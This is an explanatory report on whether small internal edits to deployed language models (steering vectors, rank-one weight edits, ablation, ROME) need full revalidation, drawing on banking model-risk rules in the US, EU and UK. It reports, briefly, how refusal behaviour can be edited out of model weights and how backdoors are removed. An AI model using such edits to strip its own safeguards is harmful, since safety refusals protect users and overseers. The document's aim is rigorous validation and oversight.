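# Should an internal edit to a deployed AI model count as a new model that needs full revalidation?

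## What is an internal edit, and what does validating a model involve?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft contracts and write software. Before they do, they usually test what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how easily someone could misuse it, and people other than its builders may review the results. This testing and review is called validation. It takes time and money, and its findings apply to the version of the model that was tested.

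A developer who finds a fault in a deployed model can sometimes correct it by changing what surrounds the model, such as the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the tools, or a filter on the output. An internal edit is a deliberate change to the trained model's own weights or activations. It may be very small, affecting a few thousand numbers in a system that has billions. The small size suggests that the old test results still hold, but the developer obtained them on a model that is, strictly speaking, no longer the one in service. No regulator appears to have written a rule specifically for internal edits.

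### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers set by training and saved in its file. Its activations are the numbers it computes each time it runs on some text. On a tax form, the printed rates would be the weights, and the sums a taxpayer fills in would be the activations.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers; in Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*,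 write out:

h_new = h_old + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

Here z_attn and z_mlp are intermediate activations inside the two parts, and the two matrices W turn them into additions to a running total called the residual stream. This sum contains everything the model has computed about a token by a given layer and passes on to later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

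Researchers edit the stream because many concepts seem to correspond, roughly, to directions in it. If d is a vector of length one in the direction for "refusing a request", then the dot product h·d (multiply the entries pairwise and add up) measures how much of that direction the state h contains. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) notes that some features don't fit this pattern at all, such as the days of the week, which models can represent in a circle.

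### Three ways to change a model from the inside

Steering adds a chosen vector to the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Developers often compute v as a difference of means. They run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

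A weight edit changes stored parameters. In its simplest form it adds to a matrix W the product of a column a and a row bᵀ:

W′ = W + abᵀ

For an input x, the edited matrix gives Wx + a(b·x), where b determines which inputs trigger the edit and a determines what the edit adds. A square matrix for 4,096-entry states holds about 16.8 million numbers, while specifying this edit takes 8,192. Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, the most common kind of small trained adapter, adds several such products and learns them from examples.

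Ablation removes a direction from the state altogether:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

An example with a two-entry state, h = (2, 1), and a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8), shows the difference between ablation and steering. The dot product of h and d is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Steering along d with α = 3 adds (1.8, 2.4) to h and gives (3.8, 3.4).

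Steering with α = −2 would also have produced (0.8, −0.6), so the two edits are indistinguishable on this one input. They give different results on a second input, h = (−1, 2), whose dot product with d is 1. Ablation gives (−1.6, 1.2), which again has no component along d. Steering with α = −2 gives (−2.2, 0.4), whose dot product with d is −1, so it has pushed the state past zero and into the opposite of the behaviour.

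| Edit | Formula | Shift it causes | Numbers that specify it, for 4,096-entry states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h′ = h + αv | The same for every input | 4,096, plus the strength α |
| Rank-one weight edit | W′ = W + abᵀ | Along a, in proportion to b·x | 8,192 for a square matrix |
| Ablation of a direction | h′ = h − (h·d)d | Along d, in proportion to how much of d is present | 4,096 |

The literature uses the term "activation steering" loosely. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), for example, applies it to both adding a vector and ablating a direction. The distinction matters for testing because only adding a vector changes the activations by the same amount for every input.

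Ablation also has a variant that works on learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a state as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used one with 65,536 features, of which about 91 were active on a typical input. To ablate a feature, they set its activity to zero, rebuilt the state from the rest, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. This subtracts the feature's contribution from the state, and changes nothing if the feature was inactive.

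### Why the stored file is a poor guide to what changed

A reviewer cannot tell how much an edit changed a model simply by comparing the model file before and after, for algebraic reasons.

Steering doesn't change the model's file, but a developer can get the same effect by editing the file. Most steps in a model have the form Wx + c, where the constant vector c is called a bias. Adding αv to the result gives Wx + (c + αv), which is the same step with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, build on this identity to put steering, LoRA and direct changes to weights into one formula, in which steering changes only the bias, LoRA changes only the matrix, and a general weight edit may change both. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is compatible with this formula if "weights" means matrices. A matrix turns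 a zero input into a zero output, so it can't supply a constant offset, but a bias can. If a model has no bias at the relevant place, as some don't, the developer has to add one.

Ablation can also be done by editing the weight file. To remove d from everything a matrix W adds to the stream, we replace W with (I − ddᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix. For the numbers above, I − ddᵀ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6) as before. The new matrix equals W − d(dᵀW), which has the form W + abᵀ with a = −d and b = Wᵀd. Ablating a direction is therefore a rank-one weight edit, repeated for each of the many matrices that add to the stream.

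The edit does have to be made in many places. The proof in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) assumes that the state reaching each matrix already contains nothing along the direction, which is true only if every earlier contribution has been edited in the same way. Suppose a developer edits just one matrix, the stream arriving there is still (2, 1), and the matrix would have added (1, 1). The edited matrix adds (0.16, −0.12) instead, so the total is (2.16, 0.88), which still has a component of 2 along d. To remove the direction completely, the developer must edit the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and, in every layer, the output matrices of attention and of the MLP. That makes 65 matrices in a 32-layer model, along with any biases that add to the stream.

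So comparing files can understate or overstate how much a model has changed. Ablating a direction at run time changes none of the stored numbers, while making the same ablation in the weights changes almost every entry of 65 matrices. Both methods produce the same outputs, apart from rounding.

Glass and colleagues found a less expected mismatch, in which an edit stayed almost intact in the weights but lost most of its effect. They took five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and edited the refusal direction out of the weights, fully in some models and partly in others. On 100 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. They then trained the edited models further on a general instruction dataset in which they estimate that about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The average refusal rate rose back to 61%, although the training had restored only 0.4% of what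 the edit had removed from the weights. The models had learned to refuse by a different mechanism, so checking that the edit was still in place would not have revealed the change. A second kind of further training, in which a reward model scored the answers, left refusals at 7%. Based on these measurements, they advise validating the steered behaviour again after any later training, which seems right.

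### When steering and weight edits are not equivalent

According to *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026), an edit folds exactly into a neighbouring linear layer when it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the state by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector m. The layer Wx + c then becomes (MW)x + (Mc + m). This includes constant steering and also the paper's own method, which applies a push that is an affine function of the state. The result is an ordinary model file that runs on standard software, and its format doesn't show that anyone steered the model.

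They also identify a limit on which edits can be written into the weights. The stream carries its old contents forward by plain addition, with no matrix on that path to modify. A developer can add a constant through a bias, but can multiply the whole stream only if, as with ablation, changing all the matrices that feed it produces the same result.

Steering that applies only at some tokens is also not equivalent to changing a bias, which would affect every token. In its experiments, *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds the vector at one layer, about two-thirds of the way up the model, and only at the last token of the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) steers image generators with vectors that are the same for every prompt and token but change between stages of generation, so a single fixed bias won't reproduce them.

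Conditional steering differs even more from a fixed weight change. The method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) checks the prompt once against a "condition" vector and adds the steering vector at each later step only if the match is close enough. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each token and each entry of the vector. Ablating an autoencoder feature is also conditional, because a cut-off determines whether the feature is active. These edits are part of the serving code, so validating the model file alone does not validate the system that customers use. When an all-or-nothing check fails on a prompt, however, the model computes exactly what the baseline model (the version tested and approved before the edit) would have computed, so testers can concentrate on when the check fires and what happens then.

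The reverse conversion, from weight edit to steering vector, is usually approximate because a constant vector can't exactly match the shift a(b·x), which depends on the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from weight changes and bounds the error.

A developer may also convert a steering vector into a weight edit without wanting an exact copy. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, treat the vector as a diagnosis of which parts of the model produce a behaviour. For each attention head and each MLP neuron that adds to the stream, they compute an edit λukᵀ in three steps:

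1. The output direction u is the steering vector scaled to length one, so the edit pushes along that direction and no other.
2. The input direction k is Wᵀv scaled to length one. The edit then acts most on the inputs where the component was already contributing to the behaviour.
3. The strength λ depends on how well the component's average output lines up with v. Components below a cut-off get no edit, and the rest get one in proportion to the excess, positive or negative.

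Putting the first two steps together gives W′ = (I + s·uuᵀ)W, where s is a single number for each component. At s = −1 this is the ablation formula, applied to one head or neuron. Other values turn the component's existing contribution up or down. Steering instead pushes every state equally, so the converted edit behaves differently by design. At matched performance on ordinary tasks, Sun and colleagues report results 17.2% better on safety than the strongest steering method they compared. If a developer tests a steered model and then ships the converted version for convenience, those tests don't cover the shipped model. Sun and colleagues say that developers should evaluate edits across diverse safety and capability tests, and they warn that edited models may circulate without a clear record of their origin.

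### What a validation contains

For a language model, validation has to cover at least four matters, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Capability is what the model can do. Testers measure it with question sets such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). When the stakes are high enough, they also test for dangerous skills.

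Propensity is what the model tends to do when it is not pushed toward a particular behavior. A model may be able to give a plain answer but still pad it with compliments. Propensities depend heavily on the setting, which makes them hard to test. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of the answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave on moral reasoning, and in 0.3% of its answers on chemistry. A validation that sampled only chemistry would have missed the problem.

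To measure resistance to misuse, testers send the model harmful requests and count refusals, as Glass and colleagues did, or run automated attacks that search for wordings the model doesn't refuse. Zhu and Khalili ran three such attacks on their steered models. Testers need a separate test for the opposite failure, refusing harmless requests.

No public benchmark can test whether a model is fit for a company's particular use, so the company must write those tests itself. For example, a shop's assistant has to state the shop's own refund terms correctly, pass a furious customer to a human, and keep one customer's order history from being shown to another.

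Validation also requires a critical review of whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, under which conditions the results hold, and which weaknesses the company accepts. The measures themselves can be poor. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared automatic measures of excessive praise with human judgements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A general-purpose model acting as judge scored 0.700, and their purpose-built measure scored 0.919.

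In a full revalidation, the company goes through all of this again as if the model were new. The reviewers start by asking whether the model is fit for its use, and they may decide that last year's tests were the wrong ones. A regression test only checks whether something that used to work has got worse. The tester repeats a test from before the change and compares the result with the baseline model's. If the assistant answered 380 of 400 refund questions correctly before the edit and 351 after it, the tester can tell that something has gone wrong without understanding how the edit works. Regression tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the failures that somebody anticipated, and an edit may cause others.

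Much practice falls between testing an edit's intended effect and validating the model for a particular use. For example, Kim and colleagues, who edit weights to remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), checked whether the backdoor was gone, how far the model's output on ordinary prompts had shifted, and how performance and safety had changed.

### A less flattering assistant

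Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant has passed validation, but customers complain that it is too effusive. When someone asks how to return a kettle, for example, it first tells them that this is an excellent question. The developer wants to make the assistant less effusive without changing anything else.

The target needs a definition before anyone can edit towards it. Vennemeyer and colleagues score the praise in a response, estimate how much the situation warrants, and count only the praise beyond that. By that measure, 15.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. Their test material was school mathematics, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and pseudo-profound statements, so the retailer would have to build a version of the test from its own conversations.

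Steering is the quickest option. The developer collects answers with and without flattery, takes the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, and subtracts some multiple of it while the model runs. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that the direction for praise is nearly at right angles to the directions for agreeing with a user, whether the user is right or wrong. This suggests that a developer might be able to cut compliments and still have the assistant agree with users who are right. However, their main steering experiments increased praise, and the retailer wants to reduce it. A vector built from examples of sycophancy in general could be riskier, because *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports one that also reduced agreement with users who had their facts right.

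The developer could edit the weights using the method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. It trains one small LoRA adapter on flattering answers and another on the opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other to get a direction in the weights. This did better than activation steering on sycophancy tests that were further from the training examples than those in earlier work, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. The retailer's complaint is mostly about tone, so that advantage may matter less here.

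Feature ablation would follow the method of Bohacek and colleagues. They had a model rewrite neutral answers in three increasingly sycophantic steps, kept the autoencoder features whose average activity never fell across the steps, and set such features to zero in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. One feature that passed their filter had the automatic label "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages". They point out that automatic labels are unreliable, but a retailer that writes to customers in German or Japanese would still want to know how switching off that feature affects its forms of address before doing so.

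Each route meets the same request but changes the deployed system differently. One adds a vector and a strength setting to the serving software, another changes the model's weights, and another runs an autoencoder inside the model at one layer. All the existing test results come from the baseline model, so the retailer has to decide which of them it can still rely on.

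## When do banks validate a changed model again?

Banks were deciding how much to re-test a changed model long before anyone steered a language model. They use statistical models to choose borrowers, price securities and calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses, and they revise those models as new data come in. Bank supervisors have written rules for when a revised model needs checking again. They wrote those rules with loans and trading books in mind, so the rules apply to the retailer's flattery edit only by analogy.

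### Why banks manage model risk

Suppose a model estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and its estimates are too low. The bank lends too cheaply, and it may not find out until borrowers stop paying, perhaps years later. The name for this danger is model risk. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) traces it to two main causes: the model contains errors, or people use a sound model for something its designers never intended. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks in the United States.)

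The OCC issued guidance on validating models in 2000. By 2011 banks were using models far more widely, partly because new capital rules encouraged it, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve extended the guidance to cover how banks build, use and oversee models. In the resulting routine, called model risk management, a bank keeps an inventory of its models, has people who didn't build a model validate it, monitors it in use, and restricts its use where the evidence for it is weak.

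The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning review by people who know enough to find a model's faults, have little to gain from approving it, and have enough standing to get it changed. An engineer who picked the steering vector and was then the only person to grade the edited assistant's answers would not meet that standard.

### Material changes under the 2011 guidance

The 2011 document, usually called SR 11-7, remained in effect for fifteen years. In it, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to review every model at least once a year. The review might simply confirm that the earlier validation still held, or it might call for more work. They also considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, but did not specify how long that should be.

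A bank was to validate any material change in a model's structure or technique, and any redevelopment of the model, before putting it into use. For smaller adjustments, such as recalibrating a model to recent data, the agencies expected an independent review. The agencies didn't define "material", so each bank had to define it in its own policies.

The agencies described a test for adjusted models called parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank runs the old and adjusted models side by side and compares both with what actually happened. If the old model predicted 300 defaults in a group of loans, the adjusted one predicted 340, and 350 borrowers defaulted, the adjustment improved the prediction, at least for the total number of defaults. If the adjusted model did no better than the old one, the agencies thought it probably needed more work before it replaced the original.

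Under SR 11-7, banks were to list any variation of a model that warranted a separate validation as a separate model in their inventories, with cross-references to the other variations. A bank therefore first judged whether a variation needed its own validation, and counted it as a separate model if it did. The bank could not have worked out how much to test the edited assistant by asking whether it was a new model.

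The flattery edit is hard to classify under these rules. Steering seems like a structural change because it adds a component to the running system, while a small adjustment to existing weights seems more like recalibration. But a developer can also put a constant steering vector into the model's biases, so a bank that judged edits by their form could demand full validation for one version and a quick review for another that behaves identically. The expectation about code is easier to apply. The agencies expected banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change. For a steered assistant, that log would have to include the vector, its strength and the layer where the software adds it.

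### The 2026 replacement, step by step

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), cites three reasons for the revision: fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

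Under SR 26-2, a bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. A language model is among the most complex models even before anyone edits it. The flattery edit adds the assumption that the chosen direction represents flattery and little else.

The bank then considers materiality, which the new text divides into exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, though a model that a bank uses to meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one it uses for something else. Either high exposure or an important purpose can justify closer oversight. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it,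 monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

An assistant that tells customers when their parcel will arrive would rank low on this scale, and one that decides who gets a refund would rank higher. The retailer should determine which kind it has before choosing any tests. But this kind of materiality depends on the model's role in the business, which the flattery edit doesn't change, so the ranking can't be used to judge whether the edit was large or small.

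The agencies write that the timing, nature and frequency of validation vary with factors including the "frequency and scope of model changes", but they give no thresholds. They also dropped the yearly review, the sentence about validating material changes before use, and the sentence about listing variations as separate models. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Banks now have more freedom to match the work to the change, but less guidance to cite when someone asks why they tested so little.

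The scope of an internal edit is hard to judge. When a bank removes one variable from a simple credit formula, anyone can see which term is gone. The retailer intends a narrow change, but a constant steering vector shifts the model's state on every input, including questions about allergens or faulty wiring. The scope of the effects is what matters for validation, and the retailer doesn't know it until it has done some testing.

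Under SR 26-2, a bank normally validates a model before first use, but an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. By analogy, the retailer could give the edited assistant to one customer in twenty, keep it away from complaints, and have staff read a sample of its answers each day. But excessive compliments are not an urgent problem, so the provision would fit better if the assistant had started showing customers one another's orders and the retailer needed a correction that afternoon.

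Many companies that edit a language model did not train it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers a similar situation, in which banks adapt a supplier's model to their own needs. Under the guidance, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating those adjustments as part of validation. The 2011 text mentioned only documenting and justifying them. This is probably the part of the guidance that best matches the case of a retailer that steers an open model, because the supplier's test results describe the model as supplied and the retailer has to evaluate its own changes.

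### What SR 26-2 leaves out

The guidance is not binding on banks. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" in footnote 3. (Agentic models carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software.) It still covers other kinds of AI, so it would apply if a bank altered some weights in a neural network that scores loan applications, but not if the bank did the same to a generative AI chatbot. Under the footnote, banks choose suitable controls for excluded systems using their own risk management practices.

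Even without the footnote, a customer-service assistant would fit the guidance poorly, because the guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. So an American bank that edits its own chatbot, much like the retailer, can borrow the principles of SR 26-2, but the guidance doesn't apply to the chatbot.

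### The European rules put numbers on a change

European law is much more specific but covers a narrower set of models. A bank in the European Union may, with its supervisor's permission, use its own models to estimate the risk of its loans. Those estimates are used to calculate the bank's risk-weighted exposure amount, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. This amount helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. If a revised model estimates less risk for the same loans, the amount falls and the bank can usually hold less capital.

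Supervisors therefore want to know when banks revise their models. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts these revisions into three classes, based partly on what has changed and partly on how far the risk-weighted amount falls.

| Class | What puts a change in this class | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | It is on a list that includes a new approach to assigning borrowers to risk grades and a new definition of default; or the risk-weighted amount falls by 1.5% for the whole banking group, or by 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get permission first |
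| Not material, advance notice | It is on a second list, which includes new data sources; or the amount falls by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months ahead |
| Not material, later notice | Everything else | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

Suppose a banking group has €400 billion of risk-weighted exposures, €20 billion of them under its mortgage model, and none of its revisions to that model is on either list. A revision that cuts the €20 billion to €17.2 billion lowers the model's figure by 14% and the group's by 0.7%, so the bank has to give two months' notice. A cut to €16.9 billion lowers the model's figure by 15.5%, so the bank needs permission. A revision that raises it to €25 billion crosses no threshold, because only decreases count. That makes sense for a capital rule, since a bank has an obvious reason to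 prefer the lower figure.

The two-month notice period gives the supervisor time to object. For a separate set of market-risk models, Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025) reports a notice period of four weeks.

Article 3(3) of the regulation forbids a bank from splitting one material change into several of lower materiality. Otherwise, a bank could stay under the thresholds by making a large revision in small steps. For example, four revisions that each reduce the mortgage figure by 4% would each fall below the 5% threshold and need only a later notice. Together they would reduce the figure from €20 billion to about €16.99 billion, a fall of just over 15%, for which the bank needs permission.

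Under Article 3(4), a bank that is unsure how to classify a change must use the highest class the change might belong to. For a material change, the European Commission requires the bank to submit documents that include its independent validation reports and the model's current and previous version numbers. For the other two classes, the bank sends a shorter file with a description of the change, its scope, proof of internal approval and, where applicable, the effect on the risk-weighted amount. The regulation therefore includes something like a graded re-test, although the grades determine what the supervisor sees and only part of what the bank does internally.

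### A proposal to require fewer approvals

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts such rules for the Commission, has proposed loosening them. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) reports that the number of material changes had strained supervisors. It also reports that banks waited too long to put changes into use, which delayed better models, and couldn't plan for a date. The Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026) records that the Commission received the draft on 30 March 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted it yet, so the 2014 rules, last amended in 2015, still apply.

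This experience is evidence against treating every edit as a new model. The EBA found that banks' requests were taking up supervisors' limited time and crowding out investigations that supervisors wanted to start themselves. A company that fully revalidates every small edit could likewise leave its testers too little time for investigations they want to start.

The draft keeps the thresholds of 1.5%, 15% and 5% but shortens the list of changes that always need permission, leaving only fundamental redesigns. For example, replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would still need permission whatever its effect on capital, because it makes the model harder to interpret and challenge. Adding a risk factor or changing the weight of an existing one would generally need only advance notice, unless it crossed a threshold or fundamentally changed how the model ranks borrowers or spreads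 them across grades. Each bank would choose how to measure whether a change in ranking or spread is fundamental.

The draft also counts modifications made at the same time as one, even if they differ in nature. Modifications of the same nature count as one even when a bank makes them at different times, such as when it changes how it treats recoveries from collateral for some types of collateral first and for others later. Changes phased in over more than a year are an exception if the bank notifies its supervisor of the plan.

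Of all these categories, the flattery edit looks most like changing the weight of an existing risk factor. The assistant is still a neural network after the edit, which turns down something the model already computes. Under the proposed rules, the retailer would give notice, and would need permission only if the assistant's behaviour shifted too far by a measure the retailer had set beforehand. Under the rule for doubtful cases, a retailer with no idea of the side effects would have to treat the edit as material. The retailer would be in doubt more often than a bank, which can often settle the question by running the new model over its loans, because the retailer has no comparably easy calculation.

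The anti-splitting rule carries over well to edits that serve a single purpose. If the retailer strengthens the steering a little each month and compares each version only with the one before, every step may look harmless. Counting the steps as one change would mean comparing the latest version with the last validated version. The rule helps less with unrelated edits. A retailer might reduce flattery in January, shorten answers in March and discourage emoji in May. The rule wouldn't combine these edits because they are separate changes, but their side effects could still add up.

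The draft would also require a bank to give advance notice of any change that clearly made its validation methods more lenient, such as removing a test without replacing it or lowering a pass mark. For changes that clearly made the methods stricter, the bank would only have to give notice afterwards. This provision is worth borrowing because if a retailer edits its assistant and relaxes its praise test in the same week, the relaxed test could miss problems caused by the edit.

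### The British version

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets expectations without numerical thresholds. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models. Each bank gives every model a tier based on its materiality and complexity. When a model changes, the depth of the independent review depends on both the model's tier and how material the change is. SS1/23 separates these two factors more clearly than SR 26-2 does. Under SS1/23, a tiny edit to a critical model and a drastic edit to a trivial one may both deserve moderate attention.

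The PRA expects each bank to write its own criteria for a material change. When a change meets them, the bank compares the model's output from before and after the change with actual outcomes. The same applies to models that recalibrate themselves, whose small automatic updates may add up to a material change over time. Banks also revalidate models periodically, usually in less detail than in the first validation.

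SS1/23 covers adjustments that a bank makes to any part of a model to deal with a known limitation, and the flattery edit fits that description fairly well. The PRA wants banks to justify such adjustments, record them in the inventory and keep them under independent validation. If a bank keeps adjusting a model for the same limitation, it should consider whether the design is at fault and whether to recalibrate or rebuild the model. By the same reasoning, a retailer that is using a third steering vector to correct a model's tone might do better to choose another model.

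The British definition of a model also covers non-numerical output, and the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) web page states that the principles apply regardless of technology. A language model that informs a bank's business decisions could therefore fall within them, whereas SR 26-2 excludes it. The amendments in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) left the text on model changes as it was.

### One output or very many

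The European thresholds work because the capital rules combine all of a credit model's estimates, which may include the chance of default and the loss if it happens, into one figure, the risk-weighted amount. Two people who disagree about a revision can still agree that it lowered this amount by 14%.

A language model has no such total. Suppose the flattery edit cuts excessive praise from 30% of answers to 8%, while correct answers on refunds fall from 95% to 93% and refusals of harmful requests fall from 90% to 84%. An average of these changes would be meaningless, and the large drop in excessive praise could hide the other two results. The retailer could set a separate limit for each behaviour, but only for the behaviours it measures.

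Banks also know what they are applying the model to. The European Commission requires a bank to hold its set of loans constant when calculating the effect of a change, so the bank can compare both versions on the same loans. The bank may use a representative sample where an exact calculation isn't feasible. The retailer can replay last month's conversations, which is well worth doing, but next month's customers will ask other things. A sample large enough to measure the assistant's usual tone may contain no attempt to extract another customer's order history.

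Counting only decreases works for capital, and it would also work for some of the assistant's behaviours, such as refusing to help with fraud. It doesn't work for tone, since too much steering could make the assistant curt, or for refusals in general, since the assistant can refuse too often as well as too rarely. A bank also eventually learns whether its model was right about a loan, because the borrower either repays or defaults. The retailer can similarly check a refund answer against its own terms, but no later event settles whether a compliment was excessive. Someone has to judge that, so the comparison between the old and new versions depends on the quality of their judgement.

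The European rules list some kinds of change that need permission even if the risk-weighted amount hardly moves. These lists are easier to transfer to AI than the percentages because they don't depend on a single figure. An AI developer could draw up a similar list of edits that always need extensive re-testing. The European lists drew on long experience of how credit models go wrong, and the EBA still wants to shorten one of them after ten years of use. To write a sensible list for internal edits, a developer would need to know which kinds of edit tend to disturb behaviours they were not meant to change, and by how much.

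## What else changes when a model's weights are edited?

Much of the published evidence on this question comes from attempts to correct facts. If a language model names a chief executive who left last year, retraining the whole model to fix one name would be too expensive. Researchers instead look for the weights that produce the old answer and change only those, which they call knowledge editing. The retailer's flattery edit changes tone rather than a fact, but a small adapter changes a matrix in much the same algebraic way, so the reasons factual edits spill over apply to it too.

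### Rewriting one fact

The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They ran the noisy prompt again, restoring one saved activation at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. Most of the effect at that stage came from the MLPs and little from attention.

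They concluded that an MLP in the middle of the model works roughly like a lookup table. Its first half turns the subject into a vector, the key k. Its second half is a matrix W that turns the key into a value, Wk, and this value carries facts about the subject into the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes W in three steps:

1. Compute the key k∗ for "Space Needle" by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
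2. Search for a value v∗ that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k∗ returns v∗, with the least total disturbance to other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit adds a rank-one matrix to the layer's weights, giving W + abᵀ. Meng and colleagues used a sample of Wikipedia text to estimate C, a matrix that summarises which keys the layer usually produces. The edit works in only one direction, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, and correcting that takes another edit.

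### Why other facts move too

For any other key k, the edited matrix returns

W′k = Wk + s(v∗ − Wk∗), where s = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Every other subject therefore receives the shift meant for the Space Needle, scaled by s. Suppose keys have two entries and C is the identity matrix. If k∗ = (1, 0) and another subject's key is k = (0.6, 0.8), then s = 0.6, and the other subject receives 60% of the shift. Its answer changes only if 60% is enough to make a different word the most probable. A test that only counts changed answers can miss substantial shifts that leave the most probable word the same.

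The matrix C reduces the spillover for keys that are common in the sample. Suppose the two entries of an ordinary key tend to have the same sign, so that C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5s elsewhere. The share that reaches (0.6, 0.8) then drops to 20%, but the share that reaches (0.6, −0.8), a rarer kind of key, rises from 60% to 100%. The formula protects typical text but increases the spillover onto unusual text, such as a retailer's product names and order codes, which are not typical of Wikipedia.

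A later, stricter method, AlphaEdit, restricts each update to the null space of the keys the developer wants to preserve, so the update gives exactly zero for those keys (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026). In the two-entry example, an update that responds only to the direction (0.8, −0.6) has no effect on (0.6, 0.8). A similar key that wasn't in the sample, such as (0.8, 0.6), still receives 35% of the shift. Real developers also work from a finite sample, so the protection is approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* cites work showing that this leakage builds up over successive edits.

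Occasionally a single edit wrecks the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) retraces 2024 findings that one ROME edit can cause this kind of collapse when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. The collapse stems from ROME's update formula. In the case the paper examined, the formula's denominator, k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, and the size of the update were both outside their usual ranges by a factor of about a thousand.

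### What the standard tests cover

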